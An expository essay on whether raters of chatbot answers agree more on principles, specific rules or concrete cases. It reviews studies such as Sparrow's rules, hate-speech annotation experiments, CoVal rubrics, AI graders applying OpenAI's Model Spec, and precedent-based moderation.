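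Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin drew almost the opposite lesson in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Both had worked with a US national commission on the ethics of medical research in the 1970s. They recalled that its members, who came from different professions and religious traditions, usually agreed on what to recommend about particular kinds of research but disagreed when they explained why. Their account suggests that the way to find consensus is to ask people about specific cases.

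The settings explain part of the difference. The commissioners spent years discussing the issues and had to agree on recommendations, while the voters answered alone and had no reason to compromise. Jonsen and Toulmin were also describing their own experience rather than reporting a controlled comparison. But the two observations would be compatible even without these differences. The same commission produced the Belmont Report, which sets out three broad principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Its members could agree on general principles and on particular recommendations while disagreeing at the level in between, about how to rank the principles when they conflict.

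The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such arrangements incompletely theorised agreements. In some, people accept a general ideal, such as equality, but disagree about what it requires. In others, judges reach the same verdict without sharing a theory of why it is right. Sunstein thinks the second kind helps people with deep disagreements live together, because a court can decide a case without first settling the argument about foundations.

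How much people agree on cases also depends on which cases a researcher picks. Suppose two raters both endorse the principle that a chatbot should be candid without preaching, but when the two aims conflict, one always puts candour first and the other always avoids preaching. If the aims conflict in only 10 of 100 ordinary prompts, the raters can agree on the other 90. If a researcher selects only prompts like the manager's, where the aims conflict, the raters agree on none, even though they endorse the same principle.

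Prothro and Grigg deliberately chose hard cases. Nearly everyone would presumably have agreed that an ordinary citizen may criticise the mayor. Much of the value-laden data on chatbots also comes from hard cases, so the low agreement in it doesn't mean that people agree less about cases in general than about principles.

Agreement on a vague statement is also weak evidence of what people would choose in a specific case, because they can accept it without giving anything up. The voters could all endorse free speech while each imagined speakers they could tolerate. Likewise, approval of both a moral objection and a neutral tone in *CoVal* doesn't settle which the manager should get. A developer learns something from a principle only if it rules out answers that people might otherwise choose. "Be respectful" rules out almost nothing in the manager's case, since raters could call either answer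 respectful.

Agreement on a case can also hide disagreement about the reasons. Two people may both prefer the moral objection, one because discrimination is unjust and the other because the manager might get sued and needs a firm warning. If the law changed to permit the plan, only the first would still want the chatbot to object.

### Which answer deserves more trust?

Freiman and Nichols give arguments for trusting abstract judgments and for trusting concrete ones, and don't choose between them. A general question isolates the morally important feature and keeps out sympathy for a particular person, while the extra details of a case may distract people from what matters. But people judge particular cases every day and rarely discuss abstract principles of desert. Adam Smith thought that only particular examples let us see clearly whether we share someone's feelings, and that virtue and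 vice in the abstract hardly move us.

Freiman and Nichols compare moral judgment with grammar. Many speakers would probably accept the rule that a name must come before any pronoun that refers to it. But they also accept "Before he went to the dance, John greased his hair", which breaks the rule. Linguists trust the judgment about the sentence and discard the rule. If moral judgment works like this, developers should trust people's judgments about concrete cases over their answers to abstract questions.

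But the comparison assumes that ordinary moral judgments determine what is right the way speakers' usage determines what is grammatical. A moral realist would reject that assumption, because everyone might share a prejudice about particular people that a general principle would expose. The comparison works better if the developer only wants to describe how a community judges.

Suppose that 70% of people agree that chatbots should not moralise, but 60% want a moral objection to the manager's plan. At least 30% must hold both views. They may not have thought of such blatant discrimination when they answered the general question, in which case their judgment about the manager is better informed. The manager's offensive wording may have provoked them into wanting a rebuke they would not otherwise support, in which case their general answer may be the better guide. Or they may see the manager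 as a justified exception, in which case both answers are right. All three explanations fit the same percentages, so we can't tell from the percentages which kind of answer is more reliable.

Follow-up questions could help distinguish them. Researchers could reword the manager's message politely to see whether people still prefer a moral objection. They could also show people several examples before asking about the principle, and ask those who hold both views whether the manager is an exception and why. To compare how consistently people answer each question, researchers would have to ask both more than once. They would need a separate test of whether the principles people endorse predict their choices in new cases.

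## Do specific rules and rubrics make raters more consistent?

Raters usually agree more when they are given specific criteria, but sometimes only because they are no longer answering the question that divided them. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) had three people judge the same 100 everyday dilemmas. In one, a teacher sees a colleague bullying students but is afraid to report it because the colleague is a close friend. The raters chose an action, read about a bad consequence of each option, and chose again. They also judged which option was better for the person described in the dilemma (here, the bully), whether or not it was right.

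| Question | How often two raters agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Which action should the teacher take? | 65–68% | 0.32 |
| The same, after reading the consequences | 66–69% | 0.36 |
| Does the text describe the person as good, bad or neutral? | 83–89% | 0.71 |
| Which action is better for the person described? | 94–98% | 0.92 |

Judging from the figures, chance agreement was about 50% both for the choice of action and for the question about the person's interests, so an uneven split of answers can't explain this gap in kappa. After reading the consequences, each pair of raters agreed on only one to four more dilemmas than before.

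Some of the disagreement about actions may be noise. If the raters had all held the same opinions, each would have had to answer against their own opinion about a fifth of the time to produce so little agreement. People departed from their usual answer roughly that often on the least stable kidney pairs. But noise of that size evidently didn't affect answers to the question about the person's interests.

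### A more reliable question or a different one?

Most raters thought the teacher should report the bullying, although silence would be better for the friend. Shafiei and colleagues found a similar conflict in 64 of the 100 dilemmas, where the person described was behaving badly and the action raters thought was right wasn't the one that benefited that person.

Suppose a developer wanted to teach a chatbot the right action but collected labels on what was best for the person described, because raters agreed on those. At most 36 of the 100 labels would match the right action, fewer than expected from coin tosses. The developer couldn't detect this problem from a kappa of 0.92, because kappa only measures how much raters agree. Shafiei and colleagues asked about the person's interests because they were testing whether chatbots treat people of different races and genders fairly, and the labels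 are valid for that purpose.

Narrow questions can still help if the broader judgment depends on their answers. Raters could judge separately whether silence would protect the friendship, whether the bullying would continue, and whether the teacher would risk losing their job. They might agree on all three but disagree about what the teacher should do, because one of them puts loyalty first. As with Coyne's proposal to divide the task into parts, somebody still has to weigh the answers.

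Raters can agree more because they understand the question better, because they are answering a different question, or because whoever wrote the criterion has already settled the contested part. Only better understanding makes them better at the original task.

### Sparrow's separate rules

DeepMind made an early attempt to replace the word "harmful" with specific rules. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a chatbot trained with 23 short rules, including "Do not make statements which are threatening" and a ban on financial advice. The researchers based the rules on studies of online harm and on advice from a legal expert.

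Raters had two tasks. In one, they picked the best of several answers, as in ordinary RLHF. In the other, they saw a single rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and judged whether it had. One reward model learned to predict which answers people preferred, and another to predict whether an answer broke a given rule. After training with both, Sparrow broke a rule in 8% of the conversations in which people tried to make it do so.

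To compare specific rules with a broad one, the researchers collected 1,078 dialogues with an earlier version of the chatbot. Two raters judged each dialogue against each specific rule and against a general rule not to make statements "that could be considered harmful". The researchers combined the specific judgments into one verdict on whether the dialogue broke any specific harm rule. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.53 for this combined verdict (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.59) and 0.37 for the general rule (0.29 to 0.46).

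This comparison is fairly well controlled because the dialogues were the same, but merging the judgments could have changed agreement by itself. Suppose a dialogue breaks two rules and each rater overlooks any given violation 20% of the time. Two raters checking one rule will agree 68% of the time. Each rater will catch at least one of the two violations 96% of the time, so their merged verdicts will agree 92% of the time, even though neither rule has become clearer. False alarms have the opposite effect, because a rater who wrongly flags 2% of harmless dialogues under each of ten rules will flag about 18% of them under at least one. It isn't obvious which effect was larger. Each rater also judged a dialogue against at most five rules, so a merged verdict may combine several people's judgments.

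The specific rules also missed some harms. When raters tried to provoke any kind of harm, at least 19 of 566 dialogues contained dangerous information or misinformation that no specific rule covered. Raters who followed only those rules would all have passed these dialogues, so they would have agreed perfectly but been wrong, at least by the standard of the general rule. Glaese and colleagues suggest keeping a general rule to discover which specific ones are missing.

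A rule can also be too narrow. Sparrow's rule against stereotypes forbids statements like "women don't make good scientists", but a chatbot could obey it and still rarely mention women when people ask about notable scientists. A rater who judges one answer at a time would not notice this. On Winogender, a test of gender stereotypes in which 0 is balanced and 1 is always stereotyped, training raised Sparrow's score from 0.06 to 0.10.

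The clearest benefit of the specific rules may have been directing raters' attention. Raters told to provoke any kind of harm rarely thought to ask for financial advice, even though their instructions listed the rule against it. The rules seem to have helped the reward model too. A version that considered each rule separately correctly identified which of two dialogues broke a rule 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a version that learned only whether a dialogue broke any rule. Both learned from the same labels, so better agreement between raters can't explain the difference, though the two versions also differed in design.

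Even with rules, judging an answer could take some discussion, which an ordinary rater working alone would not have had. One user asked Sparrow for help finding a boyfriend who was "kind and caring, like you", and Sparrow's reply included the statement that it was clearly not male. One researcher objected that this assumed the user was a woman. Another pointed out that it didn't, and a third noticed that Sparrow didn't need to mention its own gender. They concluded that the answer didn't break the rule they started with but might break a different one.

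Since Sparrow, written criteria have become longer, and AI graders now do much of the grading. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model compares answers using one principle at a time, drawn from a written list. PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University, records whether each answer falls into any of 19 categories of harm, and answers in none of them always rank as safer than answers in at least one. OpenAI's Model Spec combines broad principles with detailed rules and examples.

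### A randomised experiment on hate speech

The best test of specific criteria would assign raters at random to a broad or a specific version and have them judge the same items. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, did this with hate speech. Comparable experiments on people's choices between chatbot answers are hard to find, so this is the closest substitute. The researchers divided 60 people at random into three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

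| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (definition and detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The guidelines made raters far more consistent, whereas asking them to apply a short definition instead of their own feelings had no effect. Raters given the definition disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave their personal view, which suggests that they filled the gaps in the definition with their own opinions. A skewed mix of labels doesn't explain the result, because the figures imply that the rarer label made up about a fifth of all labels in each of the three groups.

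The result for the short definition is more worrying for RLHF, because raters told to choose the "less harmful" answer may likewise rely on their personal opinions.

Röttger and colleagues, like Coyne, think that whether to use detailed guidelines depends on what the labels are for. A social media company that enforces a content policy needs what they call prescriptive labelling, in which everyone applies one belief. Descriptive labelling records what different people believe, and detailed guidelines would destroy that information. The 20 people with guidelines presumably still had different opinions about hate speech, but their labels no longer showed those differences.

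One advantage of prescriptive labeling is that outsiders can read the guidelines and object to them. But somebody has to choose which belief the guidelines encode, and no guidelines cover everything. Röttger and colleagues mention that Facebook's moderators worked from 300 pages of rules, and that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. They also cite work in which targeted instructions reduced racial bias in hate speech labels but didn't eliminate it.

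Adding detail to a labelling scheme doesn't always make raters more consistent. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reports that more complex schemes typically produce lower agreement than a yes-or-no label. In *HarmPot* (2024), three people rated how likely social media posts were to lead to harm offline. Agreement on the amount of harm rose from 0.25 to 0.53 after the researchers rewrote the guidelines, added some categories and merged others that overlapped, such as race, ethnicity and nationality. The revised scheme was clearer but in some places less specific. Practice may also have contributed, since the two figures come from successive rounds. The researchers then chose to publish each person's ratings rather than push for more agreement.

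Examples aren't a reliable substitute for precise instructions. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) compared several versions of the instructions for the same task and found that annotators agreed most when the instructions were most precise. With vague instructions, their answers varied widely even when they had examples to follow. The task didn't involve values, though, and examples might help more on moral questions, where a definition is harder to write.

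### Would the same rater be steadier too?

None of these experiments gave people the same item twice under the same instructions, so they measured agreement between raters, not self-consistency. *An Information Retrieval Approach* reports no known earlier work on hate speech that checked whether people agreed with themselves. It argues that such checks are most valuable on subjective tasks, because two people may have different favourite ice creams, but each should give the same answer when asked twice.

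High agreement is some evidence of self-consistency. If people's labels vary at random around fixed tendencies, they will on average repeat their own labels at least as often as they match other people's. The group with detailed guidelines should therefore have repeated at least about 94% of their labels if they had judged the posts again soon afterwards. The group that gave personal views should have repeated at least about 74%, and possibly all of them, since 20 people with different but firm views would never contradict themselves. The guidelines clearly made people agree more with each other, but they may not have made anyone more self-consistent.

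The same reasoning applies to the 100 dilemmas. The raters must have been very consistent about what was best for the person described. They may have been just as consistent about what the teacher should do, or guessing. Shafiei and colleagues asked for each decision twice, but the raters read the consequences in between, so raters who changed their answers could have been responding to new information.

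### When principles agree, conflict or don't apply

Even a rater who wants to follow written principles often has to decide what those principles imply. Buyl and colleagues call this room for judgment "discretion", by analogy with judges who apply general laws to particular cases. For any pair of answers, they distinguish consensus, conflict and indifference. The two answers to the manager who wants to avoid hiring women can illustrate all three. Both answers warn about the law and neither repeats the stereotype, but only answer 1 objects on moral grounds.

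| Principles | What they imply | What is left to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Object to discrimination; warn about legal penalties | Consensus: the objection favours answer 1, and both answers give the warning | Nothing |
| Object to discrimination; keep a neutral tone | Conflict: one favours answer 1, the other answer 2 | Which principle matters more |
| Warn about legal penalties; don't repeat stereotypes | Indifference: both answers comply with both | Everything |

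More specific principles conflict less often, as Buyl and colleagues point out, but they are also more likely not to apply at all. The principles in the bottom row are clear enough that raters would probably agree on whether an answer follows them, but they don't help anyone choose between these two answers. If a developer made every principle that specific, raters could agree closely on each one and still have no guidance on the contested choice.

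Buyl and colleagues applied this scheme to PKU-SafeRLHF and to the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 data, using 21 principles from the Collective Constitutional AI project. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o judged which answer followed each principle better, or whether neither did. The principles conflicted on only 15–20% of pairs. Where the principles agreed, the human label contradicted them in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in the PKU data, and the researchers call these labels arbitrary.

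"Arbitrary" is too strong a word, because the raters had never seen the 21 principles. The researchers chose them afterwards, and Anthropic had told its raters to use their own idea of harm. Some of the principles are also controversial, such as putting the needs of marginalised communities first, or protecting free speech even when the content might be harmful, and a rater who rejects one of these isn't being arbitrary. A "consensus" can also rest on a single principle, since it requires only that at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other.

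The result also depends on how GPT-4o interpreted the principles. When GPT-4o chose the better answer overall, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, as expected, since the consensus came from its own judgments. DeepSeek-V3 went against it in 15.6% of cases in Anthropic's data, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 9.3%. These models could also decline to choose when neither answer seemed better, and the researchers left those pairs out of their rates. Human raters usually have to choose when their preferences are collected for a dataset, so some of their departures from the consensus may have been random choices between two equally bad answers.

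Some of the labels' departures from the consensus look like noise. The researchers trained two reward models on Anthropic's labels, and these models went against the consensus 22–23% of the time, compared with 28.9% for the labels. Reward models tend to learn regular patterns and miss irregular ones, so some of the labels' departures were probably too irregular to learn. The rest may include views that many raters shared, as well as the reward models' own mistakes.

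It is unclear whether PKU's 19 harm categories explain its lower rate, because the two datasets also contain different prompts, answers and raters. Raters who have just checked an answer for specific harms may well be less likely to prefer the worse one, but GPT-4o may also have found PKU's pairs easier to tell apart. An experiment that gave half of the raters the categories and the other half a general instruction could separate these explanations.

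### What the crowd's rubrics can predict

*CoVal*, which grew out of OpenAI's public consultation on its Model Spec, has even more specific rubrics, with about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. Hitzig and colleagues showed each participant six ready-made criteria per prompt, and participants wrote the others. Language models then filtered out comments such as "I like this" and unclear or self-contradictory criteria.

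The full version keeps the conflicts. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion asks for no moral or religious commentary unless the user wants it, and another asks for relevant Islamic context. To score an answer, the researchers add up the criteria it meets and divide by the highest possible score. Each criterion counts for:

weight = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

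The fourth root stops popular criteria from dominating, but it gives individuals a lot of influence. When a participant wrote a criterion, no one else rated it. If the participant gave it a 10, its weight is 10, the same as a criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average (5 times 2, the fourth root of 16).

The core version keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that don't conflict. For the manager's prompt, these say the chatbot should warn about the legal risks, challenge sexist stereotypes, mention the business advantages of women in leadership, and not encourage job advertisements aimed only at men. The core leaves out the moral objection and the neutral tone. It is probably easier to apply consistently, but it no longer addresses whether the chatbot should take a moral stand, unless a moral objection counts as challenging stereotypes.

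Even criteria in the core rubric can conflict. In one prompt, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The core rubric requires the chatbot to keep a neutral tone without personal opinions, but also to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones, which many people would consider a moral opinion. In the published scores, an answer from GPT-5 gets credit for both, although it never says outright that the relationships are equally legitimate and its sample wording leaves a blank for the family's own belief. A stricter grader could reasonably have refused credit for the affirmation, so even a criterion written for one prompt can leave room for interpretation.

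Hitzig and colleagues ran a second study to test whether the rubrics capture what people want. It used 140 of the prompts and 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the first study. For each prompt, participants ranked the crowd's earlier favourite answer, a version rewritten to meet more of the rubric, and a version rewritten to be generally clearer and more helpful. When two answers had different rubric scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The order of the scores matched the crowd's average ranking on about 75% of pairs. Random guessing would get 50% on both.

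These figures show that the rubrics predict people's preferences, but not that the rubrics make those preferences more consistent. The participants ranked whole answers in the usual way, without applying the rubric, so there was no comparison between people who used one and people who didn't. The rubric played the same role as a reward model, which can predict raters' choices without changing how they choose.

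The gap between 60% and 75% doesn't indicate greater consistency either. Suppose people split 70 to 30 on every pair, and the rubric's choice matches the majority's on 75% of pairs. It will then match an individual's choice 60% of the time (0.75 × 0.7 plus 0.25 × 0.3). Two people chosen at random will still agree on 58% of pairs, the same as without a rubric. The rubric matches the majority more often than it matches individuals because averaging people's choices removes much of their disagreement.

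How well the rubrics predict also depends on the answers. In the first study, participants ranked four answers, and the full rubric matched the crowd's order on only 61% of pairs and the core on 58%, even though the same people had written and scored the criteria. In the second study, one of the three answers had been rewritten specifically to meet the rubric. Hitzig and colleagues warn against comparing the two results directly because the sets of answers were so different. Still, the lower figures are a reason not to expect 75% accuracy on a new set of answers.

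The rubrics do help developers see what people disagree about, which ordinary preference labels don't. A developer can remove a disputed criterion and check whether the ranking changes. That can make the labels easier to argue about, even if it doesn't make them more stable.

### Three graders and one specification

If detail were enough to make raters consistent, careful readers of a long specification should agree about what it requires. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested this with AI graders instead of people in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec and asked whether each of 5,000 answers from OpenAI's models complied with it.

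Pairs of graders agreed on 68–77% of the answers, with an overall kappa of 0.42. Claude flagged 48% of the answers, while the other two graders flagged about 36%, so Claude's strictness explains some of the disagreement. But Zhang and colleagues found that no grader was always the strictest or the most lenient. After examining the disputed cases, they concluded that most disagreements came from different interpretations of the text, not oversights.

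For example, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot supplied one. o3 judged this acceptable because the curriculum contained nothing false. Claude objected that leaving out two well-established theories was itself inaccurate. In another case, a user wanted their great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the chatbot declined. Gemini approved, citing a passage in the specification that lets the chatbot push back politely when a request goes against the user's interests. Claude disapproved, citing a passage in the same specification that lets users transform their own material.

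The researchers also found direct conflicts within the specification. It requires the chatbot to assume that users have good intentions and also to withhold dangerous information. When a request might come from a researcher or from someone planning harm, any answer could violate one of these principles. In other cases, the text wasn't specific enough. For example, when a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all the models refused. Some added useful safety advice and others offered nothing more, but the graders agreed in passing every answer, so a model couldn't learn from their verdicts which refusal was better.

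These results probably understate how well graders agree on ordinary requests, because the researchers designed their scenarios to force a choice between two values. Human raters might do better or worse than these three models. Newer models may make fewer mistakes when applying a long text, but that wouldn't settle disputes where both readings are defensible.

Sparrow's raters had an easier job in one respect, because they judged one short rule at a time, while the AI graders had to find the relevant passages in a long document and decide which took priority. That may partly explain why agreement was somewhat higher for Sparrow's rules (0.53 against 0.42), although the two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. Glaese and colleagues thought that specific rules would be easier to apply but that people could keep only a handful in mind. They left the question of how detailed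 rules should be to future experiments with raters.

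## Can judgments of particular cases do the work of written principles?

A developer can rely on decisions people have already made about particular cases instead of writing ever more detailed rules. In the few experiments that compare the two, past decisions usually guided new ones better than written guidelines did. But somebody still has to decide what makes an old case relevant to a new one, and people can disagree about that as much as about the wording of a rule.

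Developers can keep case judgments as precedents and settle each new case by comparing it with old ones, as common-law courts do. Or they can infer general rules from the judgments, which produces a text that outsiders can read and criticise.

### Deciding a new case from old ones

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, turned the first idea into a procedure. Suppose a moderator has to decide whether to remove a comment from an online forum:

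1. Software finds the past comments that are most similar in meaning to the new one.
2. The moderator marks each of these as a precedent or as not applicable. A past comment doesn't apply if it differs from the new one in a way that matters to the decision.
3. The majority of the precedents settles the case. If moderators removed six of them and kept three, the new comment goes too.

The moderator judges only which old cases resemble the new one, and the verdict follows automatically. Chen and Zhang hope that this leaves less room for personal opinion than interpreting a rule does.

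They tested the procedure with 156 crowdworkers on two tasks. One used posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Workers had to decide whether the author was at fault. In the other task, they decided whether to keep or remove comments from various Reddit communities. Some workers used precedents and others used the communities' written guidelines. An answer counted as accurate if it matched the community's own decision. The researchers deliberately chose 48 hard cases for each task, on which copying the most similar past cases would be right no more than half the time. They also had GPT-3.5 do both tasks:

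| | With guidelines | With precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Moral verdicts: workers' accuracy | 49.6% | 59.2% |
| Moral verdicts: agreement between workers (kappa) | −0.13 | 0.13 |
| Moral verdicts: GPT-3.5's accuracy | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| Moderation: workers' accuracy | 50.8% | 61.7% |
| Moderation: agreement between workers (kappa) | −0.11 | 0.33 |
| Moderation: GPT-3.5's accuracy | 70.8% | 93.8% |

The workers' gain on moral verdicts was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), but their gain on moderation was. GPT-3.5 may have seen these forums in training, which could explain why it beat the workers but not why precedents helped it so much.

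The procedure can produce agreement even when workers choose precedents at random, so the rise in agreement is less impressive than it looks. Suppose that 10 of 15 retrieved cases had one outcome and 5 had the other, and that each worker marks five as precedents at random. Each worker will then reach the more common outcome 83% of the time, so two workers will agree 72% of the time. If that outcome is "keep" for half of the new comments and "remove" for the other half, kappa will be 0.44, which is higher than either figure in the table. The real workers' agreement on which cases applied was slightly below chance in both tasks. Random marking wouldn't explain their higher accuracy, though, because on these cases it would be right only about half the time.

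For the final version of the paper, published in 2025, Chen and Zhang ran a new experiment with 95 people from the groups whose standards they were supposed to apply. Members of three Reddit communities moderated comments, and two groups of crowdworkers, who differed in whether they had been targets of online abuse, rated posts for toxicity from 1 to 5. The comparison was again with written guidelines. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy rose with precedents:

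| Task | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, raters who had seen abuse but not been targets | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity, raters who had been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Moderation, r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Moderation, r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Moderation, r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

These gains are large, but the results for human participants come from few items. For example, participants judged only ten comments from r/Coronavirus. The r/AmItheAsshole task in this experiment was about which comments moderators allow, so only the earlier of the two experiments involved moral verdicts.

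Precedents also had a built-in advantage, because accuracy was measured against the moderators' decisions, and their past decisions reveal habits that no published guideline mentions. This is a fair test for a developer who wants to copy a community's practice, but it can't show whether the practice is right or whether the community's members would endorse it.

Much of the benefit came from requiring people to follow the precedents. In both experiments, participants also gave their own verdicts after looking at the past cases. In the first, these free verdicts were right 53.7% of the time on the moral task and 47.9% on moderation. In the second, they were more accurate than verdicts based on guidelines in only one of the five groups, r/AmItheAsshole, where they did better by 20 points. Showing raters examples is therefore a weak substitute for requiring them to follow precedents. But when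 raters must follow precedents or detailed guidelines, their verdicts don't show what they themselves think.

Precedents help some models more than others. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) reports that retrieved precedents raised one model's score by 5 to 22 points across three tests of online moderation but helped another much less.

### Building a library of cases

Reddit's moderators had already decided thousands of cases, but a chatbot developer may have no decided cases on a new subject. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose a way to create them, which they tried out on requests for legal advice.

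The researchers started with 33 questions, many of them from a Reddit forum on legal advice. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that has millions of US users, sells their data and runs advertisements asks what the company's legal strategy should be. The researchers held six workshops with 20 legal experts, who discussed which kinds of answer would be appropriate and what that depended on. For the game company, the experts wanted to know whether any users were children, which states the company operated in, and whether advertisers collected data too.

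GPT-4 then wrote new versions of each question that varied along these dimensions. In three versions of the game company's question, the advertisers collected no data, collected it separately, or collected it and shared it with the company. In the last step, members of the public rate the appropriateness and potential harm of five kinds of response to each case. These range from a refusal to a specific answer that cites laws. Raters can also edit the case if a detail is missing or makes no sense.

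Varying one detail at a time can reveal what people's judgments depend on. If they accept a specific answer when all the players are adults but want a referral to a lawyer when some are children, the children's presence must affect their judgment. A collection of unrelated requests would rarely show this so clearly. Feng and colleagues describe a process and some sample cases, but they don't test whether the finished library improves a chatbot's answers.

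### From rankings to rules

Researchers can also have a language model work backwards from preference labels to principles, as in *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024). The model looks at pairs of answers and proposes reasons for people's choices, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the method keeps those that best reproduce people's choices.

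Findeis and colleagues reversed every label in a set of human judgments to check that the principles came from the labels and not from the model's existing preferences. Without principles, GPT-4o's choices matched the reversed labels 27% of the time. With principles inferred from 65 reversed labels, its choices matched 66% of new ones. The researchers call the principles a "lossy" summary because a short list can't capture everything behind people's choices, and they add that other lists might work equally well.

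OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to use people's judgments to revise the rules in the company's Model Spec. About 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four answers to each of at least five prompts and explained their choices. (Their responses are also the source of *CoVal*'s rubrics.) OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

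The 80% reflects more than support for the written rules. OpenAI points out that the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the Model Spec. Having the same model rank the answers without the Model Spec would show how much of the agreement came from the rules. Another model might also find different gaps, since the three AI graders discussed earlier often disagreed about what the same document required.

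OpenAI tried two ways of turning the rankings into proposed changes to its Model Spec. In the automated method, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes, and kept those that brought the ranking closer to people's choices. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported, contradicted or didn't mention the idea behind each one. The automated method missed that participants would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The researcher noticed this, but a researcher can't read the responses of millions of people.

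OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. Reviewers considered risks that can't be seen in any single prompt. For example, participants might reasonably like a persuasive political message written for one user, but a rule that allowed such messages could help someone manipulate millions of voters.

Participants never saw the proposed rules, which OpenAI lists as a limitation of the study. It says it would have to ask participants about the change and its effects to find out whether it had interpreted them correctly. Until then, the proposals are the company's hypotheses about why people ranked the answers as they did.

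Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PolicyCraft*, had the same people judge cases, write rules and vote on them. In two university classes, 68 students drafted rules about using generative AI in their coursework. Half or slightly more of each class used a basic website for writing and discussing rules. The others used a version in which they could also add concrete cases, vote on whether to allow them, and link them to the rules:

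| | Rules proposed | Rules with strong majority support |
|---|---|---|
| First class, basic version | 31 | 7 (23%) |
| First class, version with cases | 19 | 14 (74%) |
| Second class, basic version | 19 | 7 (37%) |
| Second class, version with cases | 11 | 8 (73%) |

Students who worked with cases also found it easier to understand why others disagreed. But only their version included AI assistants that helped them draft and revise rules, so the cases may not fully explain the difference. In the second class, both groups had about the same number of popular rules, but the basic group proposed more unpopular ones. Instructors and outside raters found the rules written with cases clearer and more nuanced, but also longer.

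### The same judgments, two different rules

Suppose raters consider four requests and decide whether the chatbot should add a moral objection to its answer. They want one for the manager who hopes to avoid hiring women and for a landlord who plans to invent damage to keep a tenant's deposit. They don't want one for someone declining a party invitation or for a retiree spending their savings on a boat. Two rules fit all four judgments, but they conflict on the last two requests in the table:

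| Request | Raters' judgment | "Object to illegal plans" | "Object to plans that wrong someone else" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid hiring women | Object | Object | Object |
| Invent damage to keep a deposit | Object | Object | Object |
| Decline a party invitation | Don't object | Don't object | Don't object |
| Spend savings on a boat | Don't object | Don't object | Don't object |
| Grow cannabis for personal use where this is illegal | Not yet judged | Object | Don't object |
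| Tell friends an ex-partner's secret, where this is legal | Not yet judged | Don't object | Object |

Both rules fit all four judgments, so a developer couldn't use those judgments to choose between them. More judgments narrow the choice, but slowly. If four yes-or-no features described every request, there would be 16 kinds of request and 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible rules about when to object. Judging one request of each of four kinds would still leave 4,096 rules. Most of these are absurd, but discarding them requires values that the four judgments don't contain. Raters also contradict themselves on hard cases, so a single verdict on the cannabis request couldn't safely eliminate either rule.

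Keeping the cases as precedents still means choosing a rule, because the rule determines which precedent applies. The cannabis request resembles the landlord's if the rule is about breaking the law, and the retiree's if it is about harm to others.

The same thing happens with real preference data. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, had two models infer principles from the same PRISM judgments. DeepSeek's principles favoured answers that showed understanding of the user's concern and considered relationships. GPT-4o-mini's favoured answers that invited the user to say more or gave practical advice. DeepSeek's principles predicted 65.7% of new judgments and GPT-4o-mini's predicted 66.0%. With these scores, the two sets could disagree on as many as 68% of pairs, if they never erred on the same pair.

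Clifford and colleagues also tested two ways of applying the same list of principles to three datasets. In one, a language model read the whole list before choosing an answer. The other counted how many principles favoured each answer. The two methods agreed only 73% of the time, or 78% after the researchers improved the principles. The disagreement reflects what Buyl and colleagues call discretion, the room for judgment that written principles leave.

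Judges also face cases that precedent doesn't settle. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo cites the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's discussion of *McLoughlin v O'Brian*, an English case about a mother who suffered severe shock after seeing her injured family in hospital. The precedents were consistent with several ways of deciding it. Caputo writes that judges in such cases choose by considering justice, policy or principle, so values influence decisions most when precedent gives little guidance.

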